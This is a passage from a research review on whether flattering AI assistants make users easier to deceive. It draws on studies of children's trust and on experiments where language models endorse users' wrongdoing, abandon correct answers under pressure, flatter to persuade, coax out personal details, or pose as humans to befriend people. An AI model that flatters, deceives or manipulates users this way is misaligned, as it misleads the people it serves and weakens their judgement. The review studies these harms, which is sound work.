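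The men then acted nice or nasty through their expressions, posture and tone of voice. Children now believed the nicer man 70 per cent of the time, and favoured the relevant expert only if he was also nice. In a last experiment, one of the men had no relevant expertise, and the experimenter said so. Children still chose the nice man's answers 62 per cent of the time, rising only to 65 per cent when he was also the expert. Landrum and colleagues found the result troubling because a friendly appearance may be "a carefully crafted act of manipulation" (quoted in Jarrett).

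The two results may differ because competence is sometimes harder to see than kindness. Children can easily tell that someone who calls a ball a dog is wrong, but when they hear that a smiling man knows about eagles, they can see the smile and still have to work out whether his knowledge makes him a good judge of some unfamiliar object. Johnston, Mills and Landrum (2015), in *How do children weigh competence and benevolence when deciding whom to trust?*, asked 187 children aged three to five to choose between a mean but competent speaker and a nice but incompetent one. Yale Daily News reports that the children couldn't work out which speaker was accurate, and learned whom to trust only when someone told them.

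If this explanation is right, kindness matters most when people can't easily judge competence. That would fit the earlier finding that adults readily reject false claims when they know something about the subject. Dana knows little about the investment, so the stranger's manner may influence her more than it would if he were selling something she understood.

*Epistemic or interpersonal?*, a study of 134 children aged five to seven, found that a speaker's meanness still weakened five-year-olds' trust in what the speaker knew. Seven-year-olds were better at choosing a speaker to suit the task. A halo effect, in which one good quality makes people assume others, may partly explain the younger children's difficulty. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) note that young children expect nice people to be smart and knowledgeable people to be nice.

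Most of these experiments compare a nice speaker with a nasty one, which is an important limitation in Dana's case. *Trait or testimony* points out that children might choose the nice speaker because they distrust the nasty one, not because niceness attracts them. Fraudsters rarely compete with someone nasty, so to learn whether warmth helps them, we would need to compare a warm speaker with a neutral one.

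### People who praise

Tang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types*, showed 162 Chinese preschoolers cartoons of two teachers. One praised children and gave them gifts for finishing activities such as building with blocks, while the other only remarked that they had finished. When the teachers later gave different names for a new object, children in all age groups preferred to trust the teacher who gave praise and gifts, the youngest most strongly.

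However, the generous teacher gave presents as well as praise, so the experiment can't show the effect of praise alone. A second study, of 176 children, compared a teacher who gave gifts with one who only praised, and Tang and colleagues concluded that children are more sensitive to gifts. The children had also done what they were praised for, so the teacher was warm but not necessarily sycophantic.

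Children also seem to favour people who speak well of others. Boseovski (2012), in *Trust in testimony about strangers*, had 109 children aged three to seven watch a woman and a child describe people as nice or mean after seeing how they behaved. One was always right and the other always wrong. Both then described strangers whose behaviour the children had not seen. Children agreed with the reliable speaker 75 per cent of the time when she called a stranger nice, but 38 per cent of the time when she called one mean.

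Children's apparent weakness for pleasant speakers may be only optimism about strangers. In a separate group that heard nothing about the strangers, children called them nice on 42 of 48 occasions (88 per cent). Hearing the unreliable speaker call a stranger mean seems to have lowered that figure to 75 per cent. When the warning came from the reliable speaker, the figure was about 61 per cent. So children took warnings into account, especially reliable ones, but most still thought well of the stranger. Dana might likewise still think well of a man she already liked after her brother warned her about him.

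The experiment closest to sycophancy gives a more encouraging result. In *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018) showed people two videos of teachers looking at a boy's tracings of shapes, three good and three bad. One teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about all six. The other said it only about the good ones and called the rest okay, in an equally positive tone.

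Forty children aged four and five each made two tracings, which the experimenter put away in envelopes. Each teacher supposedly looked at one tracing and called it great, and the child then picked the better one to show to their own teacher. Most of the children (72.5 per cent) chose the tracing praised by the selective teacher. If they had simply liked the more complimentary teacher, they would have chosen the one she praised. When 86 adults did a similar task with another child's tracings, 87 per cent made the equivalent choice.

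The children were right to discount the first teacher's praise. She would have praised a bad tracing as readily as a good one, so her praise should not change a child's opinion of the tracing. The selective teacher praised every good tracing and no bad one, so her praise is strong evidence of quality.

Asaba and colleagues checked whether the children simply valued praise more when it was rare. They tested 23 four-year-olds with a teacher who praised as seldom as the selective one, but praised only the *bad* tracings. Seventeen still preferred the tracing that the selective teacher had praised.

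When asked which teacher was trying to be nice, 93 per cent of adults named the lavish teacher, but the children's answers were no better than guessing. The children therefore seem to have discounted her praise without recognising why she gave it. The persuasion research suggested that Dana might fail to discount her assistant's flattery if she saw no motive behind it, but this experiment suggests that seeing the assistant praise bad work could be enough to make her discount the flattery.

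But Dana has to be able to see that the praise is undeserved. The children could tell at a glance which of the boy's tracings were bad. Asaba and colleagues cite other experiments in which children knew about a drawing only from what people said, and there even school-age children went along with one person's praise although several others criticised the drawing. Dana mostly hears the assistant praise her own plans, which she presumably thinks are good, so she would learn more by watching it praise somebody else's bad ones.

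### When agreement passes for accuracy

In the standard experiment, children can identify the accurate speaker only by checking who agrees with what they already believe about objects such as apples and balls, so the experiment doesn't separate accuracy from agreement as clearly as it seems to. Agreement is a good test of accuracy here because three-year-olds are right about these objects, but it is a poor test for subjects such as retirement plans, where the listener's beliefs are less reliable.

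Suppose Dana answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets about 70 right. A frank adviser gets about 90 right, and makes mistakes independently of hers. The two will agree on about 66 questions, 63 where both are right and 3 where both are wrong. A sycophantic assistant agrees with her on all 100, so it is right about 70 times. Until she learns the true answers, the assistant will seem to have a perfect record, even though it is less accurate than the adviser. Judging people by whether they agree with what one already believes protects a four-year-old from someone who can't name a ball, but it could increase Dana's trust in a sycophantic assistant.

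Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) suggest one way she might notice. In *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, they observe that tracking accuracy requires both a record of what someone has said and independent knowledge of the truth. Someone who lacks these might instead consider how much a speaker has told them. They tested this with 225 children aged four to eleven, who asked a toy rabbit and a toy cow about invented words. One toy gave only answers like "a dibleur is a dibleur", which must be true but is uninformative, while the other gave answers like "a dibleur is a bird", which could be false.

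Children preferred to ask and believe the animal that gave them information, and 98 of 114 judged it better at explaining things. They also tended to believe it later about the names of new objects. But when the words were familiar and that animal was obviously wrong, for example calling a bird a shoe, another group of children preferred the speaker that was uninformative but accurate.

An assistant that answered everything with "You're right" would be like the animal that told empty truths. Dana should soon find it less useful than anyone who had something to say, but she would still prefer it to someone she thought was talking nonsense. If she is wrong about the investment, she may think her brother is talking nonsense and prefer the assistant to him.

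Assistants usually follow "You're right" with reasons, examples and a numbered plan, however, which may make them more convincing. In a second study with 159 children, Bernard and colleagues found that children thought speakers who gave more information knew more. The children also thought a speaker who said that dibleurs are birds with a very long yellow beak knew more than one who said they are birds with eyes and a beak, which all birds have. Dana might therefore lose trust in an assistant that only rephrases her plan and gain trust in one that finds new facts in favour of it. That would fit the earlier result that one-sided facts made people more certain than validation did.

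Detail can be a reasonable sign of knowledge because a detailed claim is easier to disprove. Anything that disproves "a dibleur is a bird" also disproves "a dibleur is a bird with a very long yellow beak", but a black-beaked dibleur disproves only the second. Someone who doesn't know the subject therefore has reason to stay vague, but only if they fear that someone will check. A stranger who gives Dana precise figures for an investment that doesn't exist will sound well informed unless she looks it up.

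Agreement can also mislead people who forget where it came from. If Dana tells the assistant that the investment looks sound and it agrees, she has only heard her own opinion repeated. Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, tested whether children give less weight to agreement based on shared evidence. In experiments with a total of 492 participants, four- and five-year-olds had to decide which of two jars some toys came from. Most of the people they heard named the same jar. Sometimes each person in this majority had seen different evidence, and sometimes they had all seen the same piece. The children followed the majority equally often in both cases.

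Gelpí and colleagues also cite an experiment in which five-year-olds preferred the answer of a group whose members had looked at each other's answers, while eight- and nine-year-olds preferred the answer of a group whose members had decided independently. Adults generally discount evidence that people obviously share, but sometimes count it several times when the sharing isn't obvious. A sycophantic assistant obscures the sharing by presenting Dana's opinion as its own assessment.

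### A mother's word against the child's own eyes

After six months Dana also has something like a relationship with her assistant, which might affect how far she believes it when other evidence contradicts it. The nearest parallel in research on children is their relationship with their mothers. In *Young children's trust in their mother's claims*, Corriveau, Harris and colleagues followed 147 British children. Other researchers on the project had assessed the children's attachment to their mothers at 15 months. Securely attached infants use their mother as a safe base from which to explore. Avoidant infants keep away from her, resistant infants cling to her and watch her closely, and disorganised infants behave inconsistently or seem disoriented.

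At four, the children heard their mother and a stranger give different names or uses for new objects. At five, they heard the two adults name pictures that blended two things. Some were half cow and half horse, so either adult could be right. Others were mostly one thing, such as three-quarters bird and one-quarter fish, and for these the mother always gave the name that fitted worse. The table shows how often the children chose their mother, counting both whom they asked and whom they believed.

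| Attachment in infancy | Children | New objects | Picture fits both names equally | Picture fits the stranger's name better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidant | 26 | 58% | 47% | 34% |
| Secure | 96 | 67% | 64% | 44% |
| Resistant | 9 | 74% | 72% | 58% |
| Disorganised | 16 | 63% | 52% | 52% |

Secure children trusted their mother when they had no other evidence, but tended to side with the stranger when the picture supported the stranger's claim. Resistant children trusted their mother most and did not reliably reject her claim even when the picture contradicted it. If people relate to assistants in similar ways, being close to an assistant is less of a danger than depending on it so much that they ignore other evidence.

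That extrapolates a long way from the results of nine resistant children. Attachment also correlates with other differences between families, though the results held when Corriveau and colleagues controlled for vocabulary and social class. A mother has also usually earned some trust by being right about most things.

Children sometimes trust familiar figures that have no such record. The University of Louisville's *A matter of trust* describes an experiment with 120 children in which three-year-olds believed familiar cartoon characters such as Mickey Mouse over a fruit expert when the two disagreed about unusual fruits.

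The resistant children relied most on their mother and least on the stranger. They had to choose between the two, so more trust in one meant less in the other. These results therefore don't suggest that closeness to one person makes children trust everyone.

### A stranger who knows your parents' names

In nearly all these experiments, children answer questions about words and pictures, and a wrong answer has no consequences. Mou and colleagues instead tested whether children would leave a room with a stranger. At a kindergarten, an assistant played with a child and then went out to answer her phone. A minute later a stranger came in, joined the game and claimed to know the child's parents, giving either their real names or wrong ones. The stranger then invited the child to a car outside to fetch a present, promising to bring the child straight back. The script for the version with the real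 names also included the line "You are so cute, I really like you". The researchers first tested 60 children with a female stranger, and then another 60 with a male one.

| Stranger | Age | Left when the names were right | Left when the names were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 3–4 | 69% | 57% |
| Woman | 5–6 | 47% | one child |
| Man | 3–4 | 47% | 73% |
| Man | 5–6 | 27% | one child |

The younger children often went along whether or not the stranger knew their parents' names. The older ones almost never left with someone who got the names wrong, but nearly half left with a woman who got them right. Four of the 15 older children who met a man who got the names right left with him, compared with one who left with a man who got them wrong, but these numbers are too small to show a clear difference. The older children who left took longer to decide, about four seconds instead of two and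 a half.

Here, accuracy helped the deceiver. A stranger who knows a parent's name must know the parent or have looked up the name, but may still mean harm. Checking the stranger's facts protected the older children from a careless kidnapper but left them open to one who had learned the facts beforehand. The man who writes to Dana has read her post about retirement, so he too can start with something she knows is true.

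We can't tell from this experiment whether flattery helped, because the researchers didn't test the man's approach without the compliments and the promised present. Every child who refused to leave with him had been taught not to go with strangers, compared with 6 of the 23 who left. This is weaker evidence for teaching children the rule than it seems, because older children were more likely to refuse and probably also more likely to know the rule, and the analysis compared all ages together. The children also made their choice before answering questions about what they had been taught.

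If the rule did help, it has an advantage over judging character, because a child who never leaves with strangers doesn't need to decide whether a particular stranger is nice. Similarly, Dana could refuse to invest with anyone who first contacted her online.

### Robots and voice assistants

Children also judge machines by their past accuracy, perhaps more strictly than they judge people. In *Living in a digital ecology*, three- and four-year-olds trusted voice assistants and robots that had been accurate and distrusted inaccurate ones. They generally trusted people, even those who had been wrong. Their trust in voice assistants also varied with how much they thought of the assistants as agents.

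If adults make the same distinction, they may learn little about people from a good experience with a machine, which would make carry-over less likely. But children don't make the distinction consistently. In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) studied how preschool and school-age children gained, lost and regained trust in a play partner, and found no substantial difference overall between human and humanoid robot partners. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, a review of earlier research, found that children trusted people more in some situations and robots as much or more in others, depending partly on how researchers measured trust.

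A robot's apparent feelings don't seem to make children believe it about facts. *The Minds That Matter* compared a "Mind" robot with a "Heart" robot and found that, from the age of about seven and a half, children preferred to believe the Mind robot on factual questions. On a social task, they chose the two equally often. But having feelings is different from being kind to the child, and the children hadn't spent months with a robot that agreed with them, so laboratory robots are a poor substitute for a chatbot that remembers children's worries and praises their drawings.

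### From children to adults

Some of these habits continue into adulthood. In *Informants' Traits Weigh Heavily in Young Children's Trust in Testimony*, 26 adults did the same kind of task as 81 children, with speakers who had opposite traits, such as honesty and dishonesty. Both age groups used the traits to decide whom to ask and believe. Adults were also better than children at discounting indiscriminate praise and, in some conditions, shared evidence. As people get older, they mostly learn to give more weight to what a speaker knows, so the three-year-olds' willingness to follow a kind but ignorant speaker is probably a poor guide to how Dana would behave.

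The older children's difficulties are more relevant because they come from a lack of information, and adults often lack information too. A five-year-old who has never seen a Mido and a woman who has never heard of a fund both have to rely on the speaker. Dana, however, can look things up and wait a week, which hardly any of these experiments allowed.

The standard experiment also can't measure a general loss of suspicion. The child has to choose between two speakers, so a child who would believe both can give the same answers as a child who doubts both. In signal detection terms, the experiment can show whether children distinguish good speakers from bad ones, but it reveals almost nothing about their criterion, which is how suspicious they must be before they reject a claim. If an agreeable teacher made a child more trusting of everyone, the child might still prefer the accurate speaker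 as often as before.

Experiments with one speaker at a time come closer to Dana's situation. In *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*, Ronfard and Lane (2019) studied how people form an impression of a new speaker's character and intentions and revise it over repeated encounters. Dana does something similar with her assistant, but the comparison concerns only her opinion of that assistant. Few experiments go on to introduce another speaker. The fact-checking study described earlier did, but its speakers were wrong rather than flattering.

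The tracing experiment would need only a small change to test flattery. One group of children would spend time with the teacher who praises everything and another with the selective teacher, and then a new teacher would praise a bad tracing. If the first group believed the new teacher more readily than the second did, that would support the fear about Dana. If the first group believed her less, that would support the hope that flattery teaches people to be wary. If the groups didn't differ, children probably judge each teacher separately.

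## Do adults notice when an assistant flatters or misleads them?

Unlike the children who saw a teacher praise bad tracings, Dana has to work out that her assistant would have praised almost any plan. If she doesn't, it will seem to her that an agreeable source has been right for six months, which could make her too quick to trust the stranger.

### Agreement that looks objective

Users have many opportunities to notice flattery. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour, and counted how often the replies explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, since the figures for the three collections of prompts were 48, 51 and 47. One collection came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel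 and ask whether they behaved badly. When forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such endorsement affects people. In two, participants imagined having behaved badly in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. In the three experiments, participants who received endorsement felt 62, 43 and 25 per cent more in the right, and were 28, 21 and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the endorsing AI somewhat more than the other participants trusted the critical one, and in both experiments that made this comparison they were 13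 per cent more inclined to use it again.

These figures compare endorsement with criticism, so some of the difference may come from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, and they report that people often took neutral replies as approval. This suggests Dana may not notice flattery, because someone who takes a neutral reply as approval is unlikely to find open approval excessive.

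Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues report that people mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to the sycophantic AI as after talking to the critical one. In the experiment that asked directly about objectivity, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser more objective. They may have seen less reason to discount what it told them, or they may have called it objective because they found its reply convincing.

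People seem quicker to notice too little agreement than too much. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 Americans discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. The ordinary version had no special instructions, and the other three were instructed to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic. In separate tests where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 60 per cent and the strongly sycophantic one 9 per cent. Yet participants did not rate the strongly sycophantic version significantly differently from the ordinary one on respect, satisfaction or trust. They rated the accurate version lower, giving it 3.73 out of 5 for trust, against 4.26 for the ordinary version.

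However, participants discussed policies that had no correct answer, so they never saw the sycophantic version abandon one. The accurate version may also have sounded colder, since the instructions did not control for tone.

People can tell an agreeable assistant from a neutral one when researchers ask. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* used participants' perceptions as one check that its assistants behaved as intended. But a user could know that her assistant agrees with her and still believe that it does so because she is right.

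### Loud flattery and quiet agreement

Sun and Wang found that people grow suspicious of a chatbot's agreement only when it comes with compliments. Their participants discussed driverless cars with a chatbot that began by describing both benefits and risks. Once it knew the participant's opinion, it either argued only for that side or kept presenting both. Half of the chatbots of each kind also praised the participant, while the others stayed neutral and professional. Participants then rated how artificial or insincere the chatbot seemed, and whether it was pretending in order to please. The table shows the authenticity scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

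| Chatbot's manner | Took the participant's side | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Participants found the complimentary chatbot less authentic when it took their side, but found the neutral chatbot more authentic when it did. Those who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more. In written comments, 26 people whose chatbot had complimented them and agreed with them were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a human "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. A man whose chatbot had agreed with him in a neutral tone concluded that he had been "making good points".

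The differences were at most about half a point, and the interaction between manner and agreement explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in authenticity. Compliments also had an opposite effect, making the chatbot seem more like a social partner, which was associated with more trust.

People also seem to notice little when a chatbot shifts towards their views. Sun and Wang asked participants whether the chatbot's opinions had moved towards theirs. Those whose chatbot had dropped every argument against their views averaged 4.58 out of 7, compared with 4.01 among those whose chatbot had presented both sides throughout. The instructions had made the two kinds of chatbot as different as possible, so most people would probably miss a subtler shift.

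According to the persuasion knowledge model, people discount flattery once they recognise it as a tactic. An assistant that gushes over a user's plan to retire at fifty might therefore put the user on guard, while one that calmly lists reasons for the plan would not. If developers respond to complaints by removing the compliments but keeping the agreement, users will find the sycophancy harder to detect.

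Cheng and colleagues compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. But endorsement raised moral trust (the belief that the AI has integrity) less when the reply was warm, which is consistent with Sun and Wang's finding. So a warm tone can make people a little more suspicious of an assistant without weakening its effect on their judgement.

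### How users catch it

Some users notice that their assistant is sycophantic. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The most obvious clue users reported was stock praise, such as replies that called every question excellent. Others tested the chatbot on something they already understood. One user who relied on it for a start-up proposed ideas with bad business logic, and it supported those too. Users also compared its answers with those of other models, search engines and books, or noticed that it reversed itself when they rephrased a question.

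Some users pretended to be somebody else. Dana could do the same by presenting her retirement plan as her brother's and asking what is wrong with it. She would then be like the children with the tracings, who could watch a teacher judge someone else's work.

Spotting stock praise or a chance contradiction takes little effort, but the other methods take more, and people are unlikely to use them unless they already suspect something. Most also require knowledge or a second source, so they would work better for a programmer who can recognise bad code than for someone who consults the assistant because she doesn't understand investments. Noshin and colleagues' data come from people who posted about sycophancy and had therefore noticed it, so they don't show how many users never do.

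### Telling people

Telling users that they are talking to an AI may not make them less susceptible to sycophancy. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed people identical AI-written replies but told some of them that a person had written the reply. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less and rated its quality lower. But when the reply endorsed their actions, they became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends, to the same degree as those who believed a person had written it.

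*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Cheng et al., June 2026) reports a more direct test, in which 2,610 people each discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner above the chat that identified the chatbot as an AI. For others, the banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A third version also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being, and a control group saw no banner.

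Identifying the chatbot as an AI made no detectable difference. Both explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective, and feel less inclined to use it again. But neither warning significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People who saw the warnings also felt just as understood and cared for. This may be because sycophancy works partly through those feelings, which would fit the older experiment in which praise from a computer pleased people who knew it was empty.

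The title slightly overstates the results. The explicit warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, and the estimated reductions in how right people felt were 0.08 and 0.09. Those two reductions were not statistically significant, but they are not much smaller than 0.11. The data are also consistent with a reduction of up to about 0.2, more than the 0.15 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest. The experiment does establish that any protection such a banner provides is small. Dana could read the warning every evening, come to see her assistant as less objective, and still find it almost as reassuring as before.

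### Advisers that are always wrong

Dana might also learn from experience. The experiments described so far could not show whether people lose trust in an assistant that keeps getting things wrong, because quarrels and policy debates rarely have checkable answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this.

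Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and stated how sure they were of each answer. The questions were hard enough that students got only about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answer after each conversation. The adviser was an AI model instructed to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong, as persuasively as it could. It defended the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth it always opposed the participant's answer, so the share of participants who switched shows how much they relied on it.

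The experiments differed in whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, which Jones and colleagues call feedback, and in how sure they were about the last question. The table shows how many participants the adviser persuaded in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Last question | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
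|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Yes | One they were sure about and had right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | No | One they were sure about and had right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI | Yes | One they were sure about | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | One they were sure about | 51% | 45% | – |

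With feedback, people relied much less on a consistently wrong adviser than on a consistently right one. But after seeing the wrong adviser fail four times in a row, 61 per cent still gave in to it on a question they were unsure about. Without feedback, an adviser's record made no difference to how much people relied on it. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent in the third experiment was not statistically significant, so it shows only that people failed to rely less on the adviser that was always wrong, not that they preferred it.

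The 67 per cent is worrying because participants in the third experiment had been 95 per cent sure, on average, of the correct answer to the last question, where the adviser's answer was always false. After feedback confirmed the adviser's four earlier answers, two thirds of participants trusted it enough to give up the correct answer. Without that feedback, an equally accurate adviser persuaded only 38 per cent. Feedback therefore protects people from a source that is always wrong, but it can help one that builds up a good record before deceiving them. A swindler could gain Dana's trust in the same way by paying her a small, genuine return before asking for her savings.

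Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is mostly lost rather than gained. In the first conversation of their fourth experiment, when the AI had no record, it persuaded 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it. But the rise from 38 to 67 per cent suggests that a confirmed record can also build trust, at least where people are initially hard to persuade.

### Noticing errors without distrusting the source

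Participants without feedback could apparently sense that some of the adviser's arguments were bad. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with their answer, it persuaded them 81 per cent of the time if it was right and 48 per cent if it was wrong. Yet by the end, those who had heard only false claims were as easy to persuade as those who had heard only true ones.

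In the second experiment, as with the warning labels, thinking less of a source did not make people rely on it less. They estimated that the always-wrong adviser had made more incorrect statements than the always-right one, but followed it just as readily. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep an answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, Dana might reject a few of her assistant's sillier compliments without becoming more sceptical of the rest.

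People also had trouble telling mistakes from deception. In the first experiment, participants who had learned that the adviser was wrong every time rated the likelihood that it had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the likelihood that it had been instructed to mislead them at 5.9. Sperber and colleagues' account of vigilance treats competence and benevolence as separate requirements, and these participants could tell that the adviser lacked one but not which. This confusion is harmful outside the laboratory because if Dana takes the stranger's false figure for a mistake, she may correct him and go on trusting his intentions.

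Knowledge helped people only if they were confident in it. Across the four experiments, when participants had been 90 per cent sure of the opposite answer, the AI succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when it argued for a true answer than for a false one. When they had been 50 per cent sure, the difference was about one point. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were not. Dana is unsure about the investment, so these results suggest she would find a false argument nearly as persuasive as a true one.

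### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some participants had another participant as their adviser instead of an AI. Over all five conversations, people accepted the AI's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human adviser's 65 per cent of the time. A good record helped only the AI. In the last conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90 per cent of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55 per cent. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent.

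The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and many had to defend an answer they had themselves rejected, so the results don't show that Dana will believe her assistant over her brother. The human advisers' messages were also about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for the AI, so a participant might learn that the adviser had been right and still remember a poor explanation. Participants weren't told whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Nearly all of those talking to the AI guessed correctly, but those talking to a person did no better than chance. The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from arguing better, and a swindler who lets a chatbot write his messages would have it too.

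### Flattery from an adviser

Jones and colleagues also used an AI model to label 3,563 conversations and find which tactics were associated with successful persuasion. Among people who disagreed with the AI adviser at first, the odds of being persuaded were 1.55 times as high when it flattered them. For example, if an adviser persuaded 70 per cent of people without flattery, that difference in odds would mean it persuaded about 78 per cent with flattery. Merely acknowledging the person's view, with a phrase such as "that's a common thought", was associated with failure to persuade.

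These are correlations, because nobody assigned the flattery at random. The adviser may have complimented people who were already being persuaded. To reduce this problem, Jones and colleagues looked only at the adviser's first message and controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. Flattery was then the only tactic that predicted success, and the odds ratio rose to 2.49. This makes it more plausible that flattery helps, but only an experiment that varied the flattery could settle the question. Flattery is clearly not essential, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

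### Accuracy is not agreement

Jones and colleagues varied how accurate the adviser was, not how sycophantic it was. The adviser agreed with the participant exactly half the time in the first four conversations, however accurate it had been, and always disagreed in the last. A sycophantic assistant would have agreed much more often.

Jones and colleagues held agreement constant because earlier work by Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung had found that people without feedback judge advisers partly by whether the advisers confidently agree with them. Without that cue, participants who got no feedback had almost nothing to judge advisers by, and their trust stayed level. Dana gets the cue from her assistant every evening, so her trust in it might rise even without feedback.

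Dana might also learn less from feedback. When one of these advisers opposed a participant's correct answer, the participant found out that they had been right and the adviser wrong, which is a good reason to ignore the adviser next time. But when a sycophantic assistant is wrong, Dana is usually wrong too, so she must admit her own error before she can hold the assistant's against it. She may decide instead that the mistake was reasonable, since they both made it.

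The participants had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing extra for correct answers. Dana has more at stake and far more time to observe her assistant, which could make her more discerning. But any participants who learned the right answer did so within minutes, while she may not find out for twenty years whether she saved enough to retire at fifty.

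## Do deceivers gain when they are warm and agreeable?

Suppose six months with her assistant have made Dana comfortable with compliments and quick agreement. The stranger gains from this only if he can be warm and agreeable too, and if warmth and agreement help people deceive. Several experiments provide evidence on the second condition. Whether a deceiver's warmth works *better* on people who have had a sycophantic assistant is a separate question.

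Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that, among people who have never used such an assistant, a curt swindler fools 10 in 100 and a friendly one fools 20. The table shows what might happen among people who have used such an assistant for months.

| Effect of the assistant | Fooled by a curt swindler | Fooled by a friendly swindler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
| Makes people less suspicious of everyone | 20 | 30 |
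| Makes flattery seem normal | 10 | 30 |

Friendliness helps the deceiver in every row, even when the assistant has done no harm. We therefore can't determine which row is right from an experiment that compares friendly deceivers with curt ones.

### Warm requests for personal details

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of warmth in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with one of four sets of instructions. The benign chatbot talked with the user. The direct one kept asking for personal details, and the helpful one dealt with the user's request before asking. The empathetic one was helpful too, and it also validated the user's feelings, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience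 with a chatbot.

The empathetic chatbot obtained more personal information than the benign one, but less than the direct and helpful ones. The benign chatbot rarely asked for anything, so the first difference is little evidence that warmth increases disclosure. The comparison with the helpful chatbot is more useful, because the two asked for details about equally often and differed mainly in warmth. Warmth seems to have reduced how much people disclosed.

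But the empathetic chatbot also made people less suspicious. People felt the direct and helpful chatbots asked for too much, and they often admitted giving them false or incomplete answers. They trusted the empathetic chatbot about as much as the benign one and seldom reported lying to it. Zhan and colleagues checked a sample of answers against the recruitment site's records, looked for obvious inventions, and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or helpful chatbot, four to the empathetic one and three to the benign one.

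A deceiver might well prefer fewer answers if they are true. The experiment can't show which part of the empathetic chatbot's manner mattered. A few participants found its stories artificial, but none complained about its support. The chatbot also validated people's feelings without necessarily endorsing false beliefs, so the experiment is better evidence about warmth than about sycophancy.

### A week of friendly messages

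In romance-baiting scams, fraudsters spend weeks or months befriending or courting someone before persuading them to put money into a fake investment platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, many of whom had been forced by traffickers to work in these operations.

One victim had long refused to invest. The scammer called this caution a good thing and apologised for causing any discomfort, agreeing with the victim's doubts while working to overcome them. Scammers also often let victims withdraw small early gains, which gives the scammers the kind of confirmed record that made people trust an adviser in Jones and colleagues' experiments. They drop targets who keep expressing doubts, so if Dana had become slightly less sceptical, they might keep pursuing her when they would otherwise have given up.

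Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could do the befriending. Over seven days, 22 participants each exchanged text messages with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed both partners were people, but one was an AI instructed to deny being one. The other was a university employee with six hours of training. Both partners tried to build a friendship through emotional support and regular contact, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46 per cent) installed it when the AI asked, and four (18 per cent) when the human asked.

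Participants also reported more trust in the AI than in their human partner overall. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and was not statistically significant for reliability. The researchers also measured trust in people generally as a baseline. Participants were rather sceptical of others, trusted their human partner somewhat more and trusted the AI much more. However, the baseline questions covered such things as whether most salespeople are honest, so a friendly acquaintance could easily score higher, and the difference between the two partners is more informative.

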